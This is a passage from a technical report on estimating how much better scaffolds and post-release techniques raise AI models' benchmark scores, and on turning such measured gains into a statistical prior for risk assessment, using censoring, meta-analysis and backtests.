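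The faults in SWE-bench Verified affect the difference between two set-ups less than they affect a single score, because an unsolvable problem lowers both scores. They still distort the difference on the log-odds scale. If the roughly 82 problems that OpenAI's audit implies are flawed were impossible to solve honestly, the scores on the other 418 would be about 39% and 74%, and the difference would rise from 1.21 to about 1.5.

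On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Pimpale and colleagues saw much less difference between simple and optimised scaffolds. They think this is probably because far fewer people had tried to improve scores on Cybench. A small measured gain may therefore mean only that nobody has worked hard on raising the scores.

### Scaffolds on current models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison with five recent models. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question in three scaffolds:

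- ReAct.
- A planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which the model plays three roles. It breaks the question into parts, works on each part with tools, and reviews the progress.
- A planner-then-executor scaffold, in which the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures exclude runs of Anthropic's models that crashed because of a fault in the company's service.

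| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting the crashed runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest difference is for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2. It solved 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a difference of 28 percentage points, or 1.42 in log-odds. These figures leave out crashed runs, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. If all of them would have failed, the difference is 14 points.

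Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on Level 1, where the difference shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest, but on Level 2 the difference did not shrink. An analyst therefore has no good reason to assume that elicitation gaps will shrink as models improve, although five models are too few to show how gaps change in general.

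The differences in the table can overstate the gain over a normal evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a large difference on Level 1 because it solved only 23% with the planner-then-executor scaffold. Its scores with the other two scaffolds were within about 7 points of each other, so an evaluator who had used ReAct would have gained little by trying the others. Noise also tends to inflate the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, and the analyst has to correct for this before using the differences in a prior.

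The comparison with ReAct also mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the scaffold's structure, because ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. The scaffolds that made the model plan may have partly replaced the missing reasoning, in which case the differences would be smaller with reasoning on.

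The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more models and more kinds of task. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group analysed its results for 18 models on benchmarks in software engineering, web browsing and science. The leaderboard usually tests each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and a specialist one designed for the benchmark. Switching to the specialist scaffold usually raised accuracy, although on GAIA it helped some models and made others worse. On one science benchmark, the switch made every model both more accurate and cheaper to run. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

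Gundlach and colleagues measured performance in log-odds, so their results are on the right scale for a gap prior. They caution that they measured every difference against one general-purpose scaffold, and that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance, so it would be sensible to check the published code before relying on individual figures. They also say that the data cannot show how scaffolds have improved over time or how much more they could improve.

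A measured gain can be negative, even though the elicitation gap cannot. When a new scaffold lowers a score, the actor can keep using the old one, so θ does not change. The failed attempt still matters for the prior because it shows that elicitation work does not always raise scores.

### Commercial coding tools and METR's scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so these tools might get more out of the models than a general-purpose scaffold would. METR tested this in February 2026 by measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

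To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether the comparison was unfair in several ways. Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code when its 8 million tokens ran out, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of runs in which the commercial tools had done unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that had failed only because of stray spaces or line breaks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help when there was no user, which suggests that a tool designed for working with a person may not suit a test without one.

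These results show that METR's scaffolds were competitive with the best-known commercial ones, but not that they brought out everything the models could do. METR did not test a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex. That version has different weights, and METR doubts that using it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

### Two disputes over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives a before-and-after comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes the model's unexpectedly low initial score to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest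 messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI wrote its own version of the scaffold, which kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.40 in log-odds, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI also mentions a score of 7.8%, but that is the official launch result. Using it as the baseline here would inflate the gain to 1.99.

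This is a post-release gain, because the lower score reflects how independent testers ran the model at launch. But it required no new invention, since OpenAI was already using both settings in its own products. Any customer who followed OpenAI's recommendations could have had the better set-up from the start. OpenAI also ran the test itself and had an interest in a higher score, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

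According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that its official scores use one standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use a standard set-up for ranking models, but a risk analyst should treat the standard score as a lower bound.

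When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the Standard harness ("harness" is another word for scaffold), a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, to which the table adds the differences in log-odds:

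| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 6.7 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 4.6 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.4 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 4.0 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each scaffold's best score, so the reasoning effort differs as well as the scaffold. Comparing both at maximum effort is fairer and gives 62.7% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, even with reasoning switched off, the adapter beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. An evaluator who had increased only the reasoning effort would have missed most of the gap.

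The log-odds differences range from 3.7 to 6.7, even though the adapter scores all lie within about 3 points of each other. Near 100%, a tiny change in score produces a large change in log-odds, so these differences are too unstable to use as exact measurements. The adapter scores are better coded as right-censored at the test's ceiling. A score based on the number of actions also differs from a success rate, so its log-odds are only roughly comparable to those from other benchmarks.

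ARC Prize published both sets of scores on the same day, so this is a difference between set-ups. According to TNW, much of the press coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison can't isolate the effect of elicitation, because both the model and the scaffold changed.

### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also raise a score by doing part of the task itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build scaffolds for weaker ones. The strong models could practise on 195 sample questions with answers. The weaker models were then tested with the scaffolds on 3,900 questions about what people in a story believe or want. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, a gain of 2.35 in log-odds, without changing the model's weights.

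Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code, sorting the questions by type, and enforcing the required answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found that fixed rules could exploit the structure of the questions. Asking the model to reason for longer contributed much less. The weaker of the two models they tested also gained more from the scaffolds, whereas Starace found the opposite for Anthropic's models on the harder questions.

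Harding and Sharadin's argument that a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model applies here. For misuse risk, it may not matter whether the model or the code solves the task if the actor could build or obtain the scaffold. But the gain should be counted in the data only if the actor would also have example questions with known answers and the real task is regular enough for fixed code to solve. Planning an attack on an unfamiliar network is much less regular than answering a set of benchmark questions.

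### Is there much left to gain after competent tuning?

METR tentatively concluded in 2024 that it is "not easy to dramatically increase" a model's capability once a developer has competently fine-tuned it to act on its own. METR's 2026 comparison of coding tools is consistent with this. If the conclusion is right, most elicitation gaps for current models are small, and an analyst should use a prior for the gap that is concentrated near zero.

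Several later results seem to contradict it. Developers had already trained GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 extensively, yet changing the scaffold raised the models' scores by about 1.4 in log-odds. AISI's experiments with larger token limits also found that many recent models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. In 2024, METR itself expected "substantial headroom to remain".

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baseline scaffolds. METR compared commercial tools with scaffolds that its own specialists had developed for this kind of test. The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold was minimal by design and discarded information that the model needed, and Starace used an unmodified standard version of ReAct. Gains tend to be large when the original set-up lacks something important, such as memory, and small when a competent team has already fixed the obvious problems. This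 also helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally good results for Claude Code on one benchmark, while METR found no advantage over ReAct. Gundlach and colleagues used a general-purpose baseline scaffold that METR did not use, and their tasks were different.

A well-trained model in a poor scaffold can therefore still have a large gap. Which past gains are relevant depends on how good the original elicitation was. If an experienced team has tried several scaffolds and checked the transcripts for avoidable failures, the METR results are the better guide. If the score comes from a minimal standard setup, the ARC-AGI-3 results are more relevant.

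Even competent teams can miss large improvements that nobody has thought of yet, and only post-release gains can show how often this happens. The largest post-release gain here is Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo with the Naptime scaffold, a gain of 3.84 if both teams used the same version of the model. Barnett and Thiergart chose this example to show how large gains can be, so it is probably not typical.

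### Why the "frontier lag" is not an elicitation gap

Gringras and Salahshoor report a figure that looks like the estimate an analyst needs. They call it the "publication elicitation gap", and in the May 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* its median was 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The September version gives 10.45. But they calculate it as

lag = index of the best model available at the time − index of the model in the paper.

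The two terms refer to different models, so the lag does not meet the inclusion rule. The lag also does not depend on how well the researchers elicited the model they tested. A team could get everything possible out of an old model and have a large lag but no elicitation gap, or test the best available model with a careless prompt and have an elicitation gap but no lag. The lag shows how out of date the academic literature is, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not present it as a measure of one model's hidden capability.

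They also give an illustrative calculation that multiplies the effects of poor scaffolding, missing tools, disabled reasoning and other shortcomings, resulting in about 12% of the best possible performance. As they acknowledge, four of the factors include a change of model. The scaffolding factor, for example, also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst who used these factors as data on the elicitation gap would count progress between models as part of that gap.

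### Which results are post-release gains

Three of the results are post-release gains, ranging from 0.36 to 3.84 in log-odds. The others can show how much set-ups differ, but not how much a model's score usually rises after release. The log-odds figures were calculated from the published percentages.

| Source and model | Lower and higher score | Change in log-odds | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
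| METR (2024), GPT-4 in a better scaffold | 30% and 38% | 0.36 | Post-release gain, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% and 38.3% | 1.40 | Post-release gain, measured by the developer |
| Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime | 5% and 71% | 3.84 | Post-release gain, if the versions match |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% and 62.2% | 1.21 | Difference between set-ups, if the versions match; the higher score came first |
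| Starace, Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2 | 56% and 84% | 1.42 | Difference between set-ups on one date |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 18 models | Mostly rises, some falls | Varies | Differences between set-ups |
| METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | No significant difference | Not available; measured as time horizons | Difference between set-ups |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 62.7% and 98.6% | 3.7, unstable near the ceiling | Difference between set-ups on one date |
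| Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 49% and 91% | 2.35 | Difference between set-ups in one study; code does much of the work |
| METR (2024), GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's training | 5% and 30% | 2.10 | Excluded: different weights |
| Davidson and colleagues, various models | Compute-equivalent gains, mostly above 5 | Needs the original scores | Excluded until the analyst recovers pairs with the same weights |
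| Gringras and Salahshoor, published papers | Median lag of 10.45 index points | Not applicable | Excluded: different models |

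## Turning measured gains into a prior

METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to evaluation results, because later enhancements, by the developer or by someone who has stolen the weights, could unlock more dangerous capabilities. A gap prior puts numbers on that margin by giving a probability to every possible size of the elicitation gap. Building one from measured gains takes five steps:

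1. Choose a unit in which gains on different tests are comparable.
2. Correct the gains for short follow-up, selective publication and lucky runs.
3. Pool the results across studies.
4. Predict the gap of a new model, which is more uncertain than the average gap.
5. Test the prediction on models that played no part in the fit.

### Choosing a unit

Gains in percentage points are easy to read but do not transfer from one starting score to another. METR's better scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score of 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold against 33% with the simple one, a gain of 29 points. Adding 29 points to a score of 85% would give 114%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the two gains are 0.36 and 1.21, and adding 1.21 to the log-odds of an 85% score gives a score of 95%.

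Near 0% and 100%, small differences in a score become large differences in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra's published score of 99.9% could have been between 99.85% and 99.95% before rounding, so its gain over the 54.8% it scored in the standard scaffold could be between 6.3 and 7.4 in log-odds. An analyst who does not trust the test above 95% can record this gain as "at least 2.8".

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match an improvement. It was meant to make gains on different tests comparable, but it depends on how much extra training helps, and sometimes extra training does not help at all. Davidson and colleagues found such a case when re-estimating the benefit of asking models to reason step by step. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, and the formula returned a gain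 of 0.05, which would mean that reasoning did harm, even though it had raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

Log-odds are therefore the best of the three for a gap prior, as long as scores near 0% and 100% enter as bounds.

### Gains that are still growing

The best score a model has reached so far is a lower bound on the best it will ever reach, and newer models' best scores have had less time to rise. METR published its GPT-4 result about nine months after OpenAI released the version METR tested. OpenAI published its result for GPT-5.6 Sol only a month after METR tested that model. When an analyst averages gains over models of different ages, including the recent ones lowers the average.

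One remedy is to fix a follow-up period, such as 12 months from release. For a model that has been out longer than that, the best score at month 12 measures the 12-month gain, while a model that has been out for four months gives only a lower bound. A fixed period therefore supplies some measured gains, and without them the average gap would have no finite estimate.

The follow-up period has to match the reference elicitation. A criminal group that starts work a year after a model's release can use everything published by then, so its gap is larger than on release day. Even 12 months of follow-up shows only what other people achieved, so if hardly anybody tried to improve a score, as seems to have happened with the hacking test Cybench, the gain should stay right-censored however old the model is.

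Another option is to assume a growth curve, for example

gain after time t = g(1 − e^(−t/T)),

where g is the full gap and T sets the speed. With T equal to one year, about 53% of the gap has appeared after nine months, so METR's gain of 0.36 implies a full gap of 0.68. After one month only 8% has appeared, and OpenAI's gain of 1.40 would imply a gap of 17.5, which is absurd. OpenAI had switched on two settings that it already used elsewhere, and the whole gain came at once. A smooth curve may describe the average of many models, but it should not be used to scale up a single result.

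### An example with eleven gains

The figures in Davidson and colleagues' survey illustrate how much the treatment of lower bounds can matter. The arithmetic is the same as for a gap prior, but the result can't be used as one because the figures are compute-equivalent gains and several of the techniques changed the model's weights.

For eleven of the techniques, the first figures listed in the survey's summary are four point estimates (8, 6, 5 and 10) and seven lower bounds (20, 13, 43, 26, 9, 10 and 26). Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of the gain has an exponential distribution with rate λ. Each point estimate x contributes λe^(−λx) to the likelihood, and each lower bound b contributes the tail probability e^(−λb). The product is

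L(λ) = λ⁴e^(−λS),

where S is the sum of all eleven logarithms, 12.21. The likelihood is highest at λ = 4/S, so the estimated mean is S/4. The bounds add to the total on top, but only the point estimates count in the number underneath.

| Treatment of the lower bounds | Calculation | Mean logarithm | Corresponding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.38/4 | 0.85 | 7 |
| Read them as exact | 12.21/11 | 1.11 | 13 |
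| Censor them | 12.21/4 | 3.05 | 1,130 |

The first two treatments are wrong for the same reasons they would be with any censored data. The third is correct if the exponential assumption is, but its answer is 26 times the largest figure in the data, 43. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the model expects the true logarithm to be 3.05 above any bound, however high. For a technique whose gain is reported as more than 20, the expected logarithm corresponds to a gain of about 22,600. None of the point estimates is above 10, so this can't be checked against the data.

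Other distributions give very different estimates from the same eleven figures. With a half-normal distribution, the censored estimate of the mean is 2.19, a gain of about 155. With a normal distribution, it is 1.45, a gain of about 28. The maximum likelihood for the half-normal is only 1.3 times that for the exponential. For the normal, it is three times that for the exponential, but the normal has an extra parameter to adjust. The data are consistent with all three distributions, so most of the difference between 28 and 1,130 comes from the assumed tail.

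The exponential estimate is also sensitive to single figures:

- The summary gives AlphaCode's gain as about 6, but the main text describes it as greater than 6. Recoding it as a bound leaves three point estimates and raises the mean to 4.07, a gain of almost 12,000.
- The survey has three more techniques with lower bounds, of 6, 22 and 3,900. Adding them raises the mean to 4.48, a gain of about 30,000.
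- Step-by-step reasoning enters as a bound of 9. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated it with newer models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Replacing the bound with a point estimate of 1.4, the median of those seven, lowers the mean to 2.28, a gain of about 190.

When the mean estimated from censored data is far above the largest measured gain, the analyst should try several distributions and report the range of means they give. A few well-measured large gains, or evidence of a maximum gain, would narrow that range, but more lower bounds of the same kind will not.

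### A forecast of how gains grow

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much a model released in one year would gain from techniques developed in later years, which is close to what a gap prior describes. They published the work, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, in March 2024 as part of a risk assessment project at SaferAI.

They started from Davidson and colleagues' survey, added more techniques, and estimated what each gain would be on a hypothetical average task. This average gave equal weight to five kinds of task, including question answering. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. It seemed to help with other tasks too, so they credited it with two fifths of that gain, or 8. Techniques of the same type overlap, so they multiplied the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a power below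 1. For example, adding a text-retrieval technique with a gain of 2, raised to the power of 0.2, increased the total for tools from 8 to about 9.

To combine the five types of technique, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and calculated

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13,

where each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. The last totals they list are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which combine to about 45,000. Simple multiplication would give about 860 million.

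By this method, the total grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Replacing the constant of 0.6 with values from 0.3 to 0.8 gave rates from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. Two years after release, a model would perform as if its developer had used about 100 times as much training computation, with a range from 16 to about 1,600. Lifland and colleagues describe the constant as arbitrary and ask readers not to take the rate too seriously.

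The rate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers who estimated it did not hold constant the computation that the techniques use, which biases it upwards, and they probably missed many techniques, which biases it downwards. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out. A more serious problem is that the techniques were tested on different models, often newer and larger ones, so the trend could continue even if gains on any one model were running out. Lifland and colleagues point out that practically no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. The total gain on such tasks has a limit, and extending the trend for many years would exceed it.

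The forecast must also be converted to log-odds before it can enter a gap prior. In the mathematics test where 200 times as much computation raised accuracy from 52% to 72%, a tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of 0.38 in log-odds, so the forecast implies a gain of 0.23 to 0.60 a year. In the question-answering test on which the LATS scaffold scored 71%, a tenfold increase corresponds to about 0.63, which implies 0.38 to 1.0 a year. Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend that future work measure performance directly, which would make the conversion unnecessary.

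### Published successes and lucky runs

Researchers are more likely to publish a technique that worked, and to test it on benchmarks that suit it, which biases published gains upward. Davidson and colleagues add to this bias because they usually keep the highest gain for each benchmark. The first gain listed for a technique can also be a poor guide to its gains on other tasks. For solved examples in the prompt, the first gain listed was 26, but Lifland and colleagues found two other tasks with gains above 200 and six with gains between 1 and 2.

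Suppose, with invented numbers, that true gains average 0.3 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.4, that each measurement has a standard error of 0.3, and that researchers publish only results at least two standard errors above zero. They would publish about 27% of results, with an average measured gain of 0.91 and an average true gain of 0.69. The average published gain would be about three times the true average across all techniques, partly because of noise and partly because the published techniques really were better than average.

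Unpublished results are truncated, since they never enter the data. If the analyst knows the publication rule, they can correct for this by dividing each published result's likelihood term by the probability that a result would pass the rule. In practice nobody knows the rule, so the analyst should try several.

Some of this selection is harmless, because an attacker can also pick the technique that works best, and latent capability is defined as the best the attacker could get. If a team tries ten scaffolds on one model and publishes only the best result, the model's gap is at least as large as that scaffold's true gain, and averaging in the other nine would be a mistake. Selection is harmful when it leaves out whole models or tests on which nobody found an improvement. To avoid this, an analyst can list every model released in some period that has an early independent score, and only then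 look up the best later score for each. A model whose score nobody has beaten stays on the list with a measured gain of zero.

The winner's score also needs correcting for luck. If N set-ups are equally good and each score has standard error SE, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by SE times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This expected maximum is 1.54 for ten set-ups and 2.25 for fifty. For a success rate of 30% on 200 tasks, SE is 0.154 in log-odds, so the average excess is 0.24 for ten set-ups and 0.35 for fifty. A leaderboard with fifty equally good entries could therefore show a gain about as large as METR's improvement to GPT-4. The excess is smaller if all the entries attempt the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score.

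Running the winning set-up again on new tasks removes this bias. When that is impossible, the analyst can shrink the measured gain towards the average:

corrected gain = (1 − w) × measured gain + w × average gain, with w = SE²/(SE² + τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true gains between studies. If a measured gain is 1.4 with a standard error of 0.3, the average is 0.6 and τ is 0.4, then w is 0.36 and the corrected gain is 1.11. van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, explain the theory behind such estimates. In their simulations, the intervals around them were much too narrow when τ was small but not negligible. The method also needs an average that is free of publication bias, or it will shrink every gain towards a figure that is too high.

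### Pooling the studies

A plain average would treat a gain over a minimal scaffold and a gain over an expert team's scaffold as two measurements of the same thing. A hierarchical model lets gaps differ and estimates how much they differ. For the i-th pair of scores, let

ln gᵢ = μ + aₛ + b_d − βeᵢ + uᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the elicitation gap at the time of the lower score, and μ is the overall average on the log scale. All pairs from the same study share the term aₛ, and all pairs from the same domain, such as programming or hacking, share b_d. The term eᵢ is the evaluators' initial effort, measured for instance by the logarithm of staff time, and β is how much the gap shrinks as effort increases. The remaining variation is uᵢ. The terms aₛ, b_d and uᵢ have normal distributions centred on zero, and the model estimates the spread of each.

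The logarithm keeps the gap above zero. A measured gain can still be zero or negative, because it enters the likelihood with its own error. If the measured gain is dᵢ with standard error SEᵢ, the term for a near-exact gain is

(1/SEᵢ) φ((dᵢ − gᵢ)/SEᵢ),

and the term for a gain that is only a lower bound is Φ((gᵢ − dᵢ)/SEᵢ).

The study term, aₛ, keeps one large study from dominating the prior. Gundlach and colleagues' 18 models share a general-purpose scaffold, so an unusually weak scaffold would inflate the differences for all of them. Without aₛ, the statistical model would count those 18 differences as independent evidence.

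Medical researchers pool clinical trials with similar models. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that the Bayesian version rests on exchangeability, the judgement that the effects are probably similar but that nobody could say in advance which would be larger. It does not require the studies to be a random sample from some population, which AI evaluations are not. But the gaps are not exchangeable if an analyst knows that one evaluation used a minimal scaffold, because its gap is probably larger. With the effort term in the model, the gaps need to be exchangeable only after allowing for effort.

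Higgins and colleagues also separate real differences between studies from differences in bias. The usual statistical model combines the two, so a shared bias shifts the average and varying biases widen the spread. An analyst could add a term for tests that developers ran themselves, such as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But with only one such result, the data cannot separate the bias from Sol's real gap, so the analyst would have to assume the size of the term.

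Three post-release gains are also too few to determine all these parameters, so the analyst needs a prior on each spread. The choice of prior can matter even with more data. When Higgins and colleagues changed the prior on the spread in an example with 14 studies, the lower end of the predicted range for a new study moved from −0.12 to about −0.01.

### Predicting the gap of a new model

The average gap can be well known even when individual gaps vary enormously. Higgins and colleagues illustrated this by comparing eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which agreed with one another, with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely. Both sets gave the same average and standard error, but a doctor could predict the effect in a new setting fairly well only from the first.

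A prediction has to include both the uncertainty of the average and the spread around it. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual interval for the true effect in a new study:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²),

where μ̂ is the estimated average and τ̂ the estimated spread. The multiplier t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k studies. More studies shrink SE(μ̂) towards zero but leave the real spread τ where it is. In the example with 14 studies, the 95% interval for the average effect ran from 0.18 to 0.55, and the interval for a new study from −0.12 to 0.84.

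Suppose that an analyst estimates a typical gap of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, and that individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the same scale. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the calculation uses the normal multiplier of 1.96. For a model that scores 30%, the results are:

| Quantity | 95% interval for the gap | Latent capability as a success rate |
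|---|---|---|
| Typical gap | 0.28 to 0.90 | 36% to 51% |
| Gap of a new model | 0.09 to 2.7 | 32% to 86% |

The second row is the right gap prior for a risk model because the question is about this particular model. An analyst who used the first row would conclude that the model could barely reach 50%.

The real data give a much worse result. The three post-release gains are 0.36, 1.40 and 3.84, and average 1.87. Three studies leave one degree of freedom, so t is 12.7 and the interval runs from about −24 to 28, even if the analyst ignores measurement error. The post-release gains alone are therefore almost useless for predicting the next model's gain. An analyst also needs evidence from comparisons between set-ups and a judgement about how large a gap could plausibly be.

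A histogram of measured gains can't replace this calculation, because measurement error makes measured gains vary more than true gains. Higgins and colleagues warn against predicting from such a histogram for this reason. For example, if true gains have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.3, the measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.5.

The standard interval can also be too narrow. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) reports that a valid interval needs at least about 25 studies, and many medical reviews have far fewer. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, attribute the problem to the usual formula not fully accounting for uncertainty about the spread. Their method draws a value for the spread, then an average consistent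 with it, then a new effect, and repeats this many times. In their simulations, its intervals covered the true effect at least as often as existing ones and were generally only a little wider.

A Bayesian analyst makes the same kind of draws from the hierarchical model. In each round, the analyst takes one set of values for μ, β and the spreads from the posterior, draws new study and leftover effects, adds the new model's domain and initial effort, and calculates a gap. Thousands of these gaps form the gap prior. Its shape still depends on assuming a normal distribution on the log scale. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that such an assumption always matters for predictions, though it matters less for an average.

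### Testing the prior on later models

A backtest shows how the method would have performed in the past. The analyst picks a cut-off date and fits the hierarchical model to scores published by then. For each AI model released afterwards, the analyst takes its first independent score, predicts a range for its best score 12 months later, and compares that range with the actual best score. The analyst then moves the cut-off forward and repeats the exercise. Each time, the analyst has to choose units, corrections and priors using only what was known at the cut-off, or later results will leak into the prediction.

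Pimpale and colleagues used a moving cut-off of this kind to test forecasts of benchmark scores. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The best method used the release date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the release date.

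They then forecast that by January 2026 the leading models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best one, which implies an elicitation difference of 1.74 in log-odds. For Cybench they forecast 55% and 66%, a difference of 0.46. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high. Flawed problems in the benchmark may have kept legitimate scores below about 84%, so this error is weak evidence about elicitation. Testing the forecast difference would also require scores for the same new models in the old simple scaffold.

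A backtest should score predictions of the gain, because a prediction of the final score can look accurate just by staying close to the initial score. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measures this effect for further training. Signals available before that training captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy for two base models, but only 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in gains. A gap prior can usefully be compared with a naive forecast that every new gain will equal the past average.

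A risk model also needs prediction intervals that are wide enough, which an average error doesn't measure. About 80% of later gains should fall inside the analyst's 80% intervals, and about 10% should lie above the upper end. The upper end matters more, because gains above it would make a model more dangerous than predicted. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when average coverage is about right, and calls for methods that meet stricter conditions. An analyst should check coverage separately for minimal scaffolds and for expert teams, since intervals that are too narrow for the first group and too wide for the second could average out to 80% coverage.

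If a later gain falls above the predicted interval, the prediction was too low, provided the score is free of cheating and contamination. A gain below the interval counts against the prior only if people seriously tried to improve the score, because a small gain may only mean that nobody worked on the model.

Few models are suitable, so passing the test is weak evidence. If the 80% intervals really cover only 60% of gains, there is still a 17% chance that eight or more of ten independent models will have gains inside their intervals. Models from the same developer tend to benefit from the same new scaffold, so the effective number of tests is smaller than ten.

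## What a wrong gap prior does to the estimate

A bad gap prior can easily pass a backtest on a handful of AI models, and the harm it does to the estimate does not fade as test data accumulate. A longer test measures the tested set-up more precisely, but it gives no information about what better elicitation would have added. In most statistical problems, by contrast, the likelihood eventually outweighs any reasonable prior.

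### Why more test questions do not help

Take the running example, with a score of 30%, an exponential gap prior with mean 0.5, and a flat prior on θ. The analyst's uncertainty about θ then comes from the gap and from sampling noise, and the variances add:

posterior variance of θ = variance of the gap prior + SE².

Only SE depends on the number of tasks.

| Tasks in the test | SE | Posterior standard deviation of θ | P(θ > 0) |
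|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.271 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.193 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.184 |

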